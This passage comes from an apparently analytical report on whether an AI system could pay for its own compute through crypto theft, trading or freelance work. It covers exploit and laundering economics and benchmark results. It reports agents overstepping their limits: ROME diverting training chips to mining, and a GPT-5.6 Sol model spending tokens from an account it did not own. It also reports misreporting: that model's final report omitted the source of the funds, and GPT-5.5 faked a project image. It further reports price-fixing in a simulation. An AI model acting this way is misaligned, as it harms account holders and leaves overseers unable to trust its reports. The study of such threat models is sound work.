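where ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, V is the value of a flaw and c is the cost of examining one contract. They assume that one contract in a thousand has a flaw and that each examination costs $3. The attacker then breaks even when the average flaw is worth $6,000. To reach the r of 3.75 that the earlier example needed just to hold its compute constant, the average flaw would have to be worth $22,500. The assumed share is close to what Xiao and colleagues found, which was two in 2,849, but their two flaws were worth only $1,847 each on average.

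Income also depends on luck, which averages hide. On these assumptions, an attacker with $3,000 can examine 1,000 contracts and would earn nothing about 61 per cent of the time. Because a few large thefts supply most of the income, a small actor may run out of money before it finds one, even if r is well above one on average. An actor with larger reserves can keep searching for longer.

### How the opportunity runs out

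One large theft could pay for many searches. Gervais and Zhou calculate that $100,000 would fund 33,000 further examinations. But that is more than eleven times the number of contracts left after Xiao and colleagues filtered half a year of new contracts on one of the busiest blockchains. An actor could examine other blockchains, older contracts or contracts without published code, or examine the same ones more thoroughly, but each of these would probably yield less per dollar than the first pass over the most promising targets. For example, a thief who had paid for Sonnet 4.5's sweep after GPT-5's would have gained nothing from it.

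Thieves also take the most valuable targets first, and an emptied smart contract yields nothing to the next thief. Huang and colleagues calculated the profits from 539 past thefts. The median was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million, and a single theft accounted for $513 million, nearly half of the total. An actor that happened to find a contract that valuable early on could not expect to make as much in its next cycle.

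Other people are also searching for these flaws. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the money exposed by one of the two flaws their agents had found, an anonymous volunteer secured it first and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the other flaw, a real attacker exploited it independently and took about $1,000. These cases confirm that a thief could have taken at least some of the simulated income, but only for a short time.

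Gervais and Zhou estimated how much a delay reduces an attacker's chances, using 19 past thefts for which they could date the flaw. Half of the flaws had been open for more than 24 days before the theft. They combined these periods with A1's running times and success rates. If o3-pro started as soon as a flaw appeared, it had a 46.5 per cent chance of producing a working attack before the actual theft. After a day's delay the chance was 27 per cent, and after a week 21 per cent. These thieves mostly worked without today's AI models, so the time available is probably shorter now. The head of one security company told Bloomberg that AI had cut the time hackers need to find a weakness from months to days or even hours.

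Defenders can run the same models, but Gervais and Zhou argue that they have less reason to. A thief takes the full value of a flaw, while someone who reports it typically receives about 10 per cent of that value as a reward. Under Gervais and Zhou's assumptions, a bounty hunter breaks even only when the average flaw is worth $60,000, compared with $6,000 for a thief. An actor trying to fund the loop lawfully through bounties would face the same disadvantage.

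This comparison leaves out the contract's developer, who has the full value at stake and can examine the code before it holds any money. If an examination costs $3 and one contract in a thousand has a flaw that it would catch, it pays for itself once the contract is due to hold $3,000. So developers have a stronger incentive to search than thieves do, provided that they act early. After release, it is often too late to repair the code. Only 153 of the 541 robbed contracts that Huang and colleagues collected were designed to let the developer replace the code. Older contracts are therefore likely to remain a source of income for thieves for longer than new ones.

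Total losses roughly indicate how much income is available. The cryptocurrency industry lost almost $1.5 billion to hackers in 2024, according to a count by the security company Immunefi that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Losses from DeFi since 2017 came to about $11.7 billion. The yearly figure is a loose upper limit on income from this kind of hacking, because it also includes thefts that involved stealing keys or deceiving employees.

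In the earlier example with r at 5 and a weekly cycle, an actor that started with $100,000 of compute would be stealing at a rate of $1.5 billion a year after about 15 weeks. To keep its income at that level, it would have to steal as much each year as all the world's cryptocurrency thieves stole in 2024. After the losses assumed in the example, that income would buy about $500 million of compute a year at list price.

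The ceiling on income from theft can rise. Two thefts in April 2026 took almost $600 million, Bloomberg reported, and the number of DeFi thefts that month was a record, almost double March's. Investigators suspect that AI helped, but they infer this from how sophisticated the attacks were and how suddenly they increased. Basis Desk's *Crypto Execs Warn of Autonomous AI Exploit Surge* (2026), an AI-generated news item, puts thefts in 2026 at over $7.5 billion. That figure needs better confirmation, but the 2024 total may well be out of date.

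In principle, a much stronger hacker could target the whole $130 billion held in DeFi, but investors would withdraw their money as the thefts continued. After one of the April thefts, investors withdrew some $9 billion in two days from a lending service that the thieves had used to launder the proceeds, even though nobody had hacked the service itself. Withdrawals after repeated large thefts would therefore shrink the pool much faster than the thefts themselves.

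### Agents that took resources unasked

Researchers told the agents to take the money in all of these experiments, but in two other cases agents took resources without being told to.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an AI agent called ROME, describes training the agent on tasks inside sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep its actions away from other systems. During training, ROME diverted some of the training system's chips to mining cryptocurrency, which means running calculations that a blockchain rewards with new tokens. This is evidence that an agent can start using compute as a source of income without being told to.

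The ROME case is much weaker evidence about the loop. We have no figure for what the mining earned and no sign that ROME spent any of it on becoming more capable. Mining on AI chips also generally earns less than the chips cost to rent, so an agent that paid for its own chips would have an r below one. ROME could only have made a profit because its developers were paying for the chips, which makes the case closer to theft of compute than to a profitable business.

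The other case involved a GPT-5.6 Sol model that OpenAI was training internally. On June 26, 2026, the model was working on a cryptocurrency trading prototype and had to put some contracts on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. This required a small network fee, but OpenAI had given it no funded wallet and no permission to spend from accounts it might find. According to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, the model wrote a program to look for accounts whose keys were publicly known. It checked 362 addresses, found one with enough tokens and paid the fee from it.

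The model's recorded reasoning included the question of whether this was ethical and the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Its final report described the work as complete but omitted the source of the money. OpenAI disclosed the incident in October, and Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* quotes the company's conclusion that a model can substitute its own judgement about likely harm for the account holder's permission.

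Here the agent noticed that it lacked money, obtained some and spent it on what it needed. This took little skill because the keys were already public, and the agent spent the tokens on finishing its assignment rather than on gaining more capability. Sepolia tokens also have no market value. The agent gave this as part of its justification, so it is unclear whether it would have taken tokens that were worth something.

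## Trading and paid work as a source of income

An actor that earns money lawfully avoids most of the losses a thief takes when cashing out, so it can keep the loop going on a lower income. Suppose it keeps 90 per cent of its income after fees (k = 0.9), waits to get chips at list price (b = 1) and uses 80 per cent of its compute to earn (u = 0.8). It needs an r of about 1.4 to keep its compute constant, compared with 3.75 for the thief in the earlier example. But it has to find someone willing to pay it, and anyone else with the same skill can compete for the same money.

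### Why trading profits do not grow with capital

A trader profits from knowing something about future prices that current prices don't yet reflect. Traders call this advantage an edge, and their own orders use it up. Someone who wants to buy a lot of shares quickly has to accept offers from sellers who ask for more and more, so the price rises while they are still buying. This effect, known as market impact, roughly follows a square-root law in markets as different as shares, futures and Bitcoin:

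price move ≈ Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Here σ is the volatility (the typical size of a day's price change), Q is the order size, V is the value traded in a day, and Y is a constant close to one. An order four times as large moves the price about twice as far.

For example, take an invented share with a volatility of 2 per cent and a daily volume of $400 million. A trader correctly expects it to rise by 0.5 per cent. If Y is one and the trader loses the full price move on the whole order, the results are:

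| Order | Price move | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.10% | $4,000 |
| $4 million | 0.20% | $12,000 |
| $11.1 million | 0.33% | $18,500 |
| $25 million | 0.50% | $0 |
| $36 million | 0.60% | –$36,000 |

Profit peaks at an order of about $11 million, which earns less than five times as much as the $1 million order. A $25 million order makes no profit. The exact figures depend on a simplification that ignores two partly offsetting effects. The first shares in an order cost less than the last, which raises profit, but the trader will also push the price down when it sells, which lowers it.

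A trader can spread its orders over several days or many different shares, but its edge may fade in the meantime, and it needs a separate edge in each new market. Even the Medallion fund, which has the best-known record in trading, pays out profits to limit its size.

Small traders face a different problem, the cost of computing each decision. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of standard tests. If a trading decision cost as much and the trade earned 0.4 per cent, the agent would have to put more than $6,600 into the trade just to pay for the decision. It would also have to pay for decisions that led to no trade or a losing one.

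### How much to reinvest

A trader with an edge still has to decide how much of its money to risk at a time. The Kelly rule, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956, is to choose the stake that maximises the average logarithm of wealth, because this makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it, the best fraction of wealth to stake is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of winning. A gambler who wins 55 per cent of such bets should therefore stake 10 per cent of their money on each one.

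| Stake | $100,000 after 55 wins and 45 losses |
|---|---|
| 5% | $146,000 |
| 10% | $165,000 |
| 20% | $99,000 |
| 40% | $1,100 |

Larger stakes do worse because gains and losses multiply. At a stake of 40 per cent, one win and one loss leave 84 per cent of the original money. The average over all possible runs is still about fifty times the starting sum, but a few extremely lucky runs account for nearly all of it.

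A gambler who makes many small bets using the Kelly rule still has about a one in two chance of losing half their starting money at some point. Overconfidence also leads people to stake too much. Someone who believes they win 60 per cent of the time will stake 20 per cent of their money on each bet, and if the true figure is 55 per cent, their money will not grow at all. Many professionals stake half of what the rule prescribes, which keeps about three-quarters of the growth.

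The rule also limits how fast trading can drive the loop. A trader's Sharpe ratio, S, is its average yearly return above the safe interest rate, divided by the volatility of its returns. For a trader who makes many small trades and can borrow freely, the fastest possible growth rate is S²/2 per year. At a Sharpe ratio of 1, money can double in about 17 months. At a ratio of 2, which is very good by professional standards, it can double in about four months. These figures ignore market impact and assume the trader reinvests all its profits, but money spent on compute stops earning trading returns.

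### Language models as traders

The best-known live trial is Alpha Arena, run by the lab Nof1. Nof1's stated aim, in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, was to find out whether a language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance. Nof1 gave six models the same prompts and $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks in autumn 2025.

Six AI models in a crypto trading contest together turned $60,000 into about $42,300. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. The other four lost between 42 and 59 per cent, with GPT-5 last at $4,126. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the largest loss slightly higher, at 63 per cent.

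Qwen's profit is weak evidence of skill. The six balances had a standard deviation of about $3,450, and Qwen finished 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The best of six equally skilled traders would finish about 1.3 standard deviations above the average by luck alone.

A second two-week round, which ended in December 2025, went better. According to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025), xAI's Grok 4.20 made money in all four competitions and gained 12 per cent on average. GPT-5.1 came second. An earlier Grok and GPT-5 had finished in the bottom two places in the first round, so either the newer models were much better or the rankings were largely luck. A gain of 12 per cent every two weeks would multiply a trader's money about nineteenfold in a year, a rate no fund has come close to sustaining.

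Two weeks is too short to distinguish skill from luck. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 needs about a year of results before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, and one with a ratio of 1 needs about four years. A fair test would also compare each model's returns with those from simply holding the same coins, since a rising market can produce gains without skill.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models at trading for 50 days, using live prices from the US stock market and the prediction market Polymarket. Models that scored higher on a general ranking of chatbots did not get better trading results.

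*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a problem closer to the one Kelly studied. The models were given detailed historical data and bet on a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, where they had to make their money grow as fast as possible over the long run. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports that eight leading systems took part and that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money. These systems date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Still, none of these trials shows an AI trader with a lasting edge, let alone one that earns enough to pay for its own compute.

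### Freelance work

The evidence for paid work is stronger and has changed quickly. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, from logos and sound effects to architectural plans and 3D models. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent received the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compared its work with the professional's. A project counted as complete if a reasonable client would have accepted the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

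In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. By 10 November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report from Welingelichte Kringen. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 21.3 per cent.

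A completed project isn't necessarily profitable, because the agent also has to pay for its failed attempts. The projects were worth $143,991 in total, or about $600 each. The six that Manus completed were cheaper, worth $1,720 in total, or $287 each. The table shows what an agent would earn per attempt at each of these average prices, next to the most it could spend.

| Agent | Projects completed | Income per attempt at $600 | Income per attempt at $287 | Spending limit per project |
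|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | $15 | $7 | $30 |
| Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.3% | $50 | $24 | $50 |
| Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | $95 | $45 | $150 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $248 | $118 | $150 (assumed) |

The $30 limit comes from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, for which the Center for AI Safety set the July limits. If Fable 5.2 had the same limit as Fable 5 and used all of it, its r would be between 0.8 and 1.7, a range that includes the 1.4 the lawful earner needs. The true r could well be higher, because the testers chose limits that most projects would not reach. If Fable 5.2 spent half the limit, its r would be between 1.6 and 3.3. A year earlier, Manus would have had to spend less than $7.17 per project to break even.

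This calculation leaves out the work of getting paid. The test supplied the projects, but a freelancer has to find clients, pay the platform's fee, pass its identity check and deal with complaints. An agent that fails on 59 per cent of its projects would soon collect bad reviews. It could protect its reputation by sending only its good work, but it would have to recognise which work was good. When the Center for AI Safety used an AI agent as a judge, it accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model itself.

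The projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that high scores on such tests would not imply that AI can do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Epoch AI, where Brand and Burnham work, has since tried models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65 per cent on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

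But an agent can earn money without doing a whole job. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a system that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week running nonstop. An agent with that income and that cost would have a surplus of about $32 a week and an r of about 1.2, which is too low for growth under the assumptions above.

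### Running a business

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The experiment, Project Vend, lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit, although employees could still talk them into bad deals. Most of the customers were Anthropic employees, so even the later profits are weak evidence of how the shop would do against ordinary competitors.

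Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, up from about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro a few months earlier. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. In a version with several competing machines, Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices, which would be illegal for real businesses in most countries.

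Newer models can set up more ambitious businesses. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the writer asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Whether the service can reach the $20,000 target depends on how many salespeople subscribe.

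### Does competition leave a margin?

The optimistic case for the loop is that labour this cheap should be profitable somewhere. If Fable 5.2 spent $26.54 on each freelance project, each accepted project would cost about $64, while the median client paid $200. Many copies could work day and night and take on jobs too small to interest a company. They would need only a few overlooked niches to make a profit.

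The objection is that anyone can rent the same model, including the client. Let p be the price of a job, s the share of attempts that clients accept and c the cost of an attempt. Then

r = p × s / c

Rivals can cut their prices until they only just cover their costs. If they use the same model equally well, the price p falls to the cost per success, c / s, and the ratio of revenue to cost, r, falls to one. The lawful earner's compute would then shrink by 28 per cent per cycle. A better model raises r only in proportion to its advantage in cost per success. If Fable 5.2 succeeds 41.3 per cent of the time and rivals succeed 21.3 per cent of the time, r would be 1.9 if attempts cost the same, but just below one if Fable's attempts cost twice as much.

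Freelance platforms already show some of this pressure. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅, reports that Upwork, a large freelance platform, acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. The median project in the Remote Labor Index falls well within that range. The number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026. Clients don't need to hire a human or an AI freelancer for a translation or poster they can get from a chatbot.

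Prices are falling even where demand is growing. The number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 per cent in a year, while competition cut the average income per contract by 13 per cent. Total income from these contracts therefore grew by about 65 per cent. 虎嗅 also describes a senior marketing consultant who used AI to double her number of clients while raising her hourly rate by 20 per cent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds larger budgets for AI-related projects, though both companies have an interest in that result. These gains seem to go mainly to people whom clients trust with complicated work, and a new agent without a reputation would find it hard to earn that trust.

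An advantage in the model itself may not last long either. On 17 November, a week after the standings that put Fable 5.2 far ahead, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that Astra beat Fable 5.2 on another test of professional work at about 5 per cent of the cost per task. OpenAI made the comparison itself and used different settings for the two models. If the claim is even roughly right, anyone who bases the price of Fable's work on Fable's costs could soon face much cheaper competitors.

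A developer has an advantage over its customers because it can use a new model before anyone else can rent it. Freelance work would be a poor use of that head start if each cycle takes a month or more, since the developer would have time for only one or two before rivals caught up.

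## What is lost in turning stolen funds into spendable money

The worked example assumed that a thief loses half the proceeds in cashing out, which makes k 0.5. Reports on real thefts rarely give this number directly. Instead, they give one or more of four other quantities, often without distinguishing them.

| Quantity | Meaning | What follows for k |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen or recovered | Someone has blocked the tokens, or the victim has them back | The thief cannot spend this share, so it sets a maximum for k |
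| Still traceable | Investigators can see which addresses hold the tokens | Nothing yet, because the thief may still be able to sell them |
| No longer traceable | Investigators have lost the trail | The thief has probably hidden or sold the tokens, at an unknown price |
| Spent | The thief has bought something with the money | This share sets a minimum for k |

Investigators can watch stolen tokens move between private wallets but may have no means of stopping them. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, notes in its yearly update on cryptocurrency that these transfers stay visible on public blockchains but involve no regulated company that has to report them (FATF, 2026). It can also be hard to establish who is behind them, according to the update.

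### How investigators follow stolen tokens

Addresses on a public blockchain do not name their owners. Investigators start from the address that received the stolen tokens and follow every transfer out of it. Since one person can control thousands of addresses, investigators also group addresses that probably have the same owner, which is called clustering. For example, a single Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and the payer needs the key to each, so one person or company usually controls them all.

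Investigators also label the addresses of known services. They can find an exchange's addresses by opening an account there and making small payments, or by checking court records. Tracing companies combine clusters and labels in databases and sell exchanges access to them. An exchange's software then raises an alert when a deposit comes from a suspicious address. After the theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, researchers identified the first addresses within 18 minutes, according to the security company Hacken.

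Clustering and labelling involve guesswork, and estimates built on them can differ widely. An advisory from the US Senate Banking Committee cites two tracing companies' figures for the Chinese networks that launder cryptocurrency. Chainalysis counted just over $16 billion passing through them in 2025, while TRM Labs counted more than $100 billion. Chainalysis declined to give Reuters details of its methodology. Chainalysis, TRM Labs and their competitor Elliptic all sell tracing, so they benefit when crime looks large and when tracing looks effective.

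### How a freeze works

Most exchanges hold their customers' tokens and record who owns what in an internal database. A thief who deposits tokens at an exchange therefore hands over control of them. If an alert connects the deposit to a theft, the exchange can lock the account until the police or a court claims the tokens. Hacken reports that in the Bybit case, about $150,000 reached one exchange, which froze it, and the authorities later seized it.

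Seizures of this kind are piecemeal. The *Complaint for Forfeiture* (2025), filed in a US case in March, lists them by exchange. Law enforcement took 20 USDT, a stablecoin worth a dollar, from the exchange AscendEX in December 2024 and another 355,904 USDT in January. From another exchange they took two XRP tokens, worth about $5, and two days later nearly 387,000 more, worth about $965,000. The small first transfers were probably tests.

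Whether an exchange acts on an alert depends partly on the rules where it operates. As of April 2026, FATF had assessed 149 jurisdictions against its standards for cryptocurrency businesses and rated only 52 of them fully or largely compliant.

The issuer of a stablecoin can freeze stolen tokens without waiting for the thief to deposit them anywhere. A smart contract records how many tokens each address holds, and the issuer can add an address to a blocked list. The contract then rejects any transfer from that address, so the tokens stay in the thief's wallet but are useless. The issuer can also destroy them and create the same number for the victim or the authorities. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025), in a case over about 868,000 USDT, names Tether as the company that manages USDT's smart contracts and reserves.

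Tether uses this power often. Over twelve months it blocked 4,858 addresses holding more than $2.24 billion, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal. That averages about $460,000 per address. Only 3.6 per cent of blocked addresses have ever been unblocked, and Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT frozen in 2025. Tether's own figure for the total frozen was about $4.2 billion by February 2026, according to Whale Alert's *Tether froze $4.2B in USDT over 3 years* (2026). Unchained reports that a unit Tether runs with TRM Labs and the blockchain TRON has frozen over $450 million since September 2024, in some urgent cases within 24 hours.

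A stablecoin issuer can freeze only its own tokens. Nobody issues bitcoin or ether, the main token of the Ethereum blockchain, so a thief who swaps stablecoins for either one holds funds that no issuer can freeze. After a stablecoin company froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to a Cambodian financial conglomerate that launders money, the conglomerate launched its own dollar token and advertised it as impossible to freeze, according to FATF. But a seller of AI chips would have little reason to accept such a token, so its holder would still need to cash out.

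Investigators can also trace and seize stolen funds long after a theft. In March 2025 the FBI seized $15.1 million in USDT that it had traced to four thefts from 2023, according to CryptoNewz's *US DOJ Seeks to Seize $15M in USDT*. The thieves had held some of their tokens for more than a year before losing them. Waiting for attention to fade therefore delays an actor that depends on reinvesting, without making the money safe.

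### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, hackers took about 500,000 ether, worth nearly $1.5 billion, from Bybit. They had tampered with the software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff unknowingly signed over control of a wallet. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Two early interventions stopped some of the money. By the next day, according to The Block's *Bybit offers 10% bounty to anyone who assists in recovering funds*, the mETH Protocol had blocked the withdrawal of tokens worth about $43.5 million, and Tether had frozen $181,000. Bybit then promised rewards for help freezing the rest and opened a public website to track it. CoinDesk (2025) reported that by 25 February the site was following 6,338 addresses and listed $42.3 million as frozen.

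Over the next two months, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, posted three fuller breakdowns, which ForkLog (2025) and Digital Money Box's *Bybit* reported. In June, FATF (2025) published a recovery rate.

| Date in 2025 | Frozen | Still traceable | "Gone dark" | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | just over 3% | – | – | CoinDesk |
| 4 March | 3% | 77% | 20% | ForkLog |
| 20 March | 3.5% | 88.9% | 7.6% | Digital Money Box |
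| 21 April | 3.8% | 68.6% | 27.6% | ForkLog |
| 26 June | 3.8% ("recovered") | – | – | FATF |

The share that had "gone dark" fell by more than half between the first two breakdowns. Either investigators traced funds they had lost track of or Bybit changed how it counted, so a token counted as dark can later be counted as traceable. The 3.8 per cent that FATF called recovered is the same share that Zhou had called frozen two months earlier, and Bybit had probably not yet got most of that money back.

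"Laundered" is also ambiguous. Digital Money Box reports that the hackers laundered all of the money in ten days, but the same article describes 88.9 per cent of it as traceable. The hackers spent those ten days swapping the stolen tokens for others, mainly bitcoin, which was held in more than 9,000 wallets by 20 March. The swaps made the tokens harder to follow, but the hackers still had to find buyers for them.

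Laundering the funds stolen from Bybit took months. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* cites a later count from Bybit's tracking site, by which more than 60 per cent of the funds, or $868 million, could no longer be traced. Elliptic estimated that the hackers laundered over $1 billion within six months, according to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* (2026). The Defiant's *North Korean Hackers Have Laundered Over $1 Billion Stolen From Bybit* reports that over 80 per cent disappeared to Chinese money launderers and decentralised platforms in about the same time.

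In August 2026, almost eighteen months after the theft, Bybit (2026) announced that it had recovered $48.4 million and that more than 28 exchanges and other custodians were holding a further $30.5 million. Together, these sums are about 5.4 per cent of the stolen money. If the recovered sum includes the $43.5 million withdrawal that the mETH Protocol blocked at the start, later efforts have recovered only about $5 million. Bybit has also sued North Korea and obtained a US court order against moving the identified assets, and the German and Swiss authorities have shut down two services that the hackers used. These efforts may make future thefts harder to launder, but they came too late to prevent most of the laundering in this case.

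The frozen share therefore caps k at about 0.95 for Bybit. The minimum is unknown because nobody outside North Korea can tell how much of the money the government has spent. The blockchain trail ends before the spending starts. RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026), a comment from the British defence think tank, describes stolen funds passing through organised crime networks, human intermediaries and cash, where blockchain software can't trace them.

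### Thefts that ended differently

In August 2021 a hacker took more than $600 million from Poly Network, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. Tether froze about $33 million of it, and the hacker returned nearly all the rest within about two weeks. This was a much better outcome than Bybit's, but it depended on the hacker choosing to return the money. It is hard to tell how much fear of being identified influenced that choice. A state-backed thief has no such fear, and an AI system acting for nobody would have no prison sentence to avoid.

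In April 2026, hackers took about $300 million from Kelp DAO, a DeFi service. Within days they were moving about $175 million of it through services that obscure its origin, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026). By early May, a New York court was hearing a dispute over $71 million in tokens that had been frozen after a hack the claimants blame on North Korea. If this money came from Kelp DAO, as the timing suggests, defenders froze almost a quarter of the proceeds, more than four times the share in the Bybit case.

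The victims of a theft may not benefit from a freeze. *North Korea Victims Fight Crypto Co. Over $71M Frozen Funds* (Setty, 2026) reports that the claimants in New York, who hold $696 million in older court judgments against North Korea, want to collect the frozen $71 million themselves. The thief has lost the money whoever wins, so the outcome makes no difference to the loop.

### Rates across many thefts

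Chainalysis counted more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, about 59 per cent of it by North Korea (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*). The Bybit theft accounts for over 40 per cent of the $3.4 billion, so a recovery rate for the whole year would mostly reflect that one case.

Chainalysis estimated that criminals of all kinds laundered $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* (2026). The $2.24 billion in stablecoins that Tether froze in twelve months is about 2.7 per cent of that. The comparison is rough because the periods don't match exactly, other issuers and exchanges freeze funds too, and the $82 billion may count some money more than once. Still, it gives no reason to think that freezes take a large part of most criminals' income.

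### What launderers charge

A thief who avoids a freeze still has to pay someone to take the tokens. ForkLog reports that Chainalysis has identified several kinds of business in the Chinese-language networks, including brokers who exchange tokens without asking where they came from and platforms that knowingly buy stolen tokens at a discount. Launderers find customers through marketplaces that hold the money until both sides have delivered, which is useful because a thief cheated by a broker cannot go to the police.

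Launderers have little reason to publish their prices, so their fees have to be estimated. Whoever buys stolen tokens risks having them frozen. If that risk is about 5 per cent, as in the Bybit case, a buyer needs a discount of at least that much, plus enough to pay for bank accounts, couriers and people who lend their names. Competition keeps the discount down, because a thief can try another buyer. A reasonable assumption is that fees and discounts take 10 to 30 per cent of a small sum. They probably take more of a very large one, perhaps 20 to 40 per cent, because few buyers can handle hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimate of k below relies on these assumed percentages and is no more reliable than they are.

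Launderers' limited capacity also explains some of the delay. According to Chainalysis, the Chinese-language networks handle about $44 million a day. At that rate, a $1 million theft would occupy all of them for about half an hour and the Bybit money for 33 days, or about five days if TRM Labs' much higher estimate is right. In practice, the networks have other customers, and the Bybit hackers moved their first $1 billion at an average of about $5.5 million a day, an eighth of Chainalysis's figure.

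### How much a thief keeps

For a theft of around $1 million, k is probably between 0.6 and 0.85, assuming that freezes take 5 to 15 per cent on average. That range allows for a somewhat higher freeze rate than in the Bybit theft, because a newcomer has fewer trusted buyers than North Korea. For a theft of around $1 billion, the Bybit estimates suggest that 68 to 80 per cent gets through laundering in six months.

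| | About $1 million | About $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Share that reaches a buyer | 85–95% | 68–80% within six months |
| Share of that left after fees and discounts | 70–90% | 60–80% |
| k | 0.6–0.85 | 0.4–0.65 |
| Delay | one to six weeks | about six months |

The delay for small thefts is a judgement. These thefts don't strain the launderers' capacity, but a thief still has to find a buyer and wait for payment. For large thefts, k would rise to between 0.57 and 0.76 if the hackers eventually sold everything except the frozen 5 per cent, but the money would take longer to arrive.

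Both ranges describe averages. A small theft may pass through a single account, so the thief could lose all of it or none, and an actor without reserves may not survive a total loss. The range for large thefts is based on one state with years of practice and existing contacts among launderers, so an AI system or a small gang that stole $1 billion would probably keep a smaller share.

So the share lost appears to rise slowly with the size of the theft. If k falls from 0.7 to 0.5 as thefts grow a thousandfold, a theft that is 1 per cent larger brings in about 0.95 per cent more spendable money. That would only slightly weaken the conditions for accelerating growth.

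The wait for the money slows growth more than the share lost. In the earlier example with r at 5, suppose the other steps in a cycle take a week in total. A small thief who keeps 70 per cent of the money (k = 0.7) and waits three weeks for it would double its compute in about 31 days. If k fell to 0.5 with the same wait, doubling would take 67 days. If k stayed at 0.7 but the wait rose to six months, it would take 208 days. With both changes, it would take about 15 months.

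## How much compute money can buy at short notice

An actor with spendable money still has to find someone with chips to rent or sell. The compute a dollar buys, relative to the list price, is b in the loop-gain formula, and turning money into compute also adds a delay to each cycle. During 2026 b fell and the delay grew, because AI companies and their customers booked most of the chips that data centres could supply.

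### Renting, buying and building

The quickest way to get chips is to rent them on demand, by the hour, without a contract. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The hourly price of an H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022 and that the industry still uses as a standard for comparison, rose from $3.85 to $4.50. The price of the newer B200 rose from $7.15 to $8.50. The B200 does a little over twice as many operations per second, so it is slightly cheaper for the same work.

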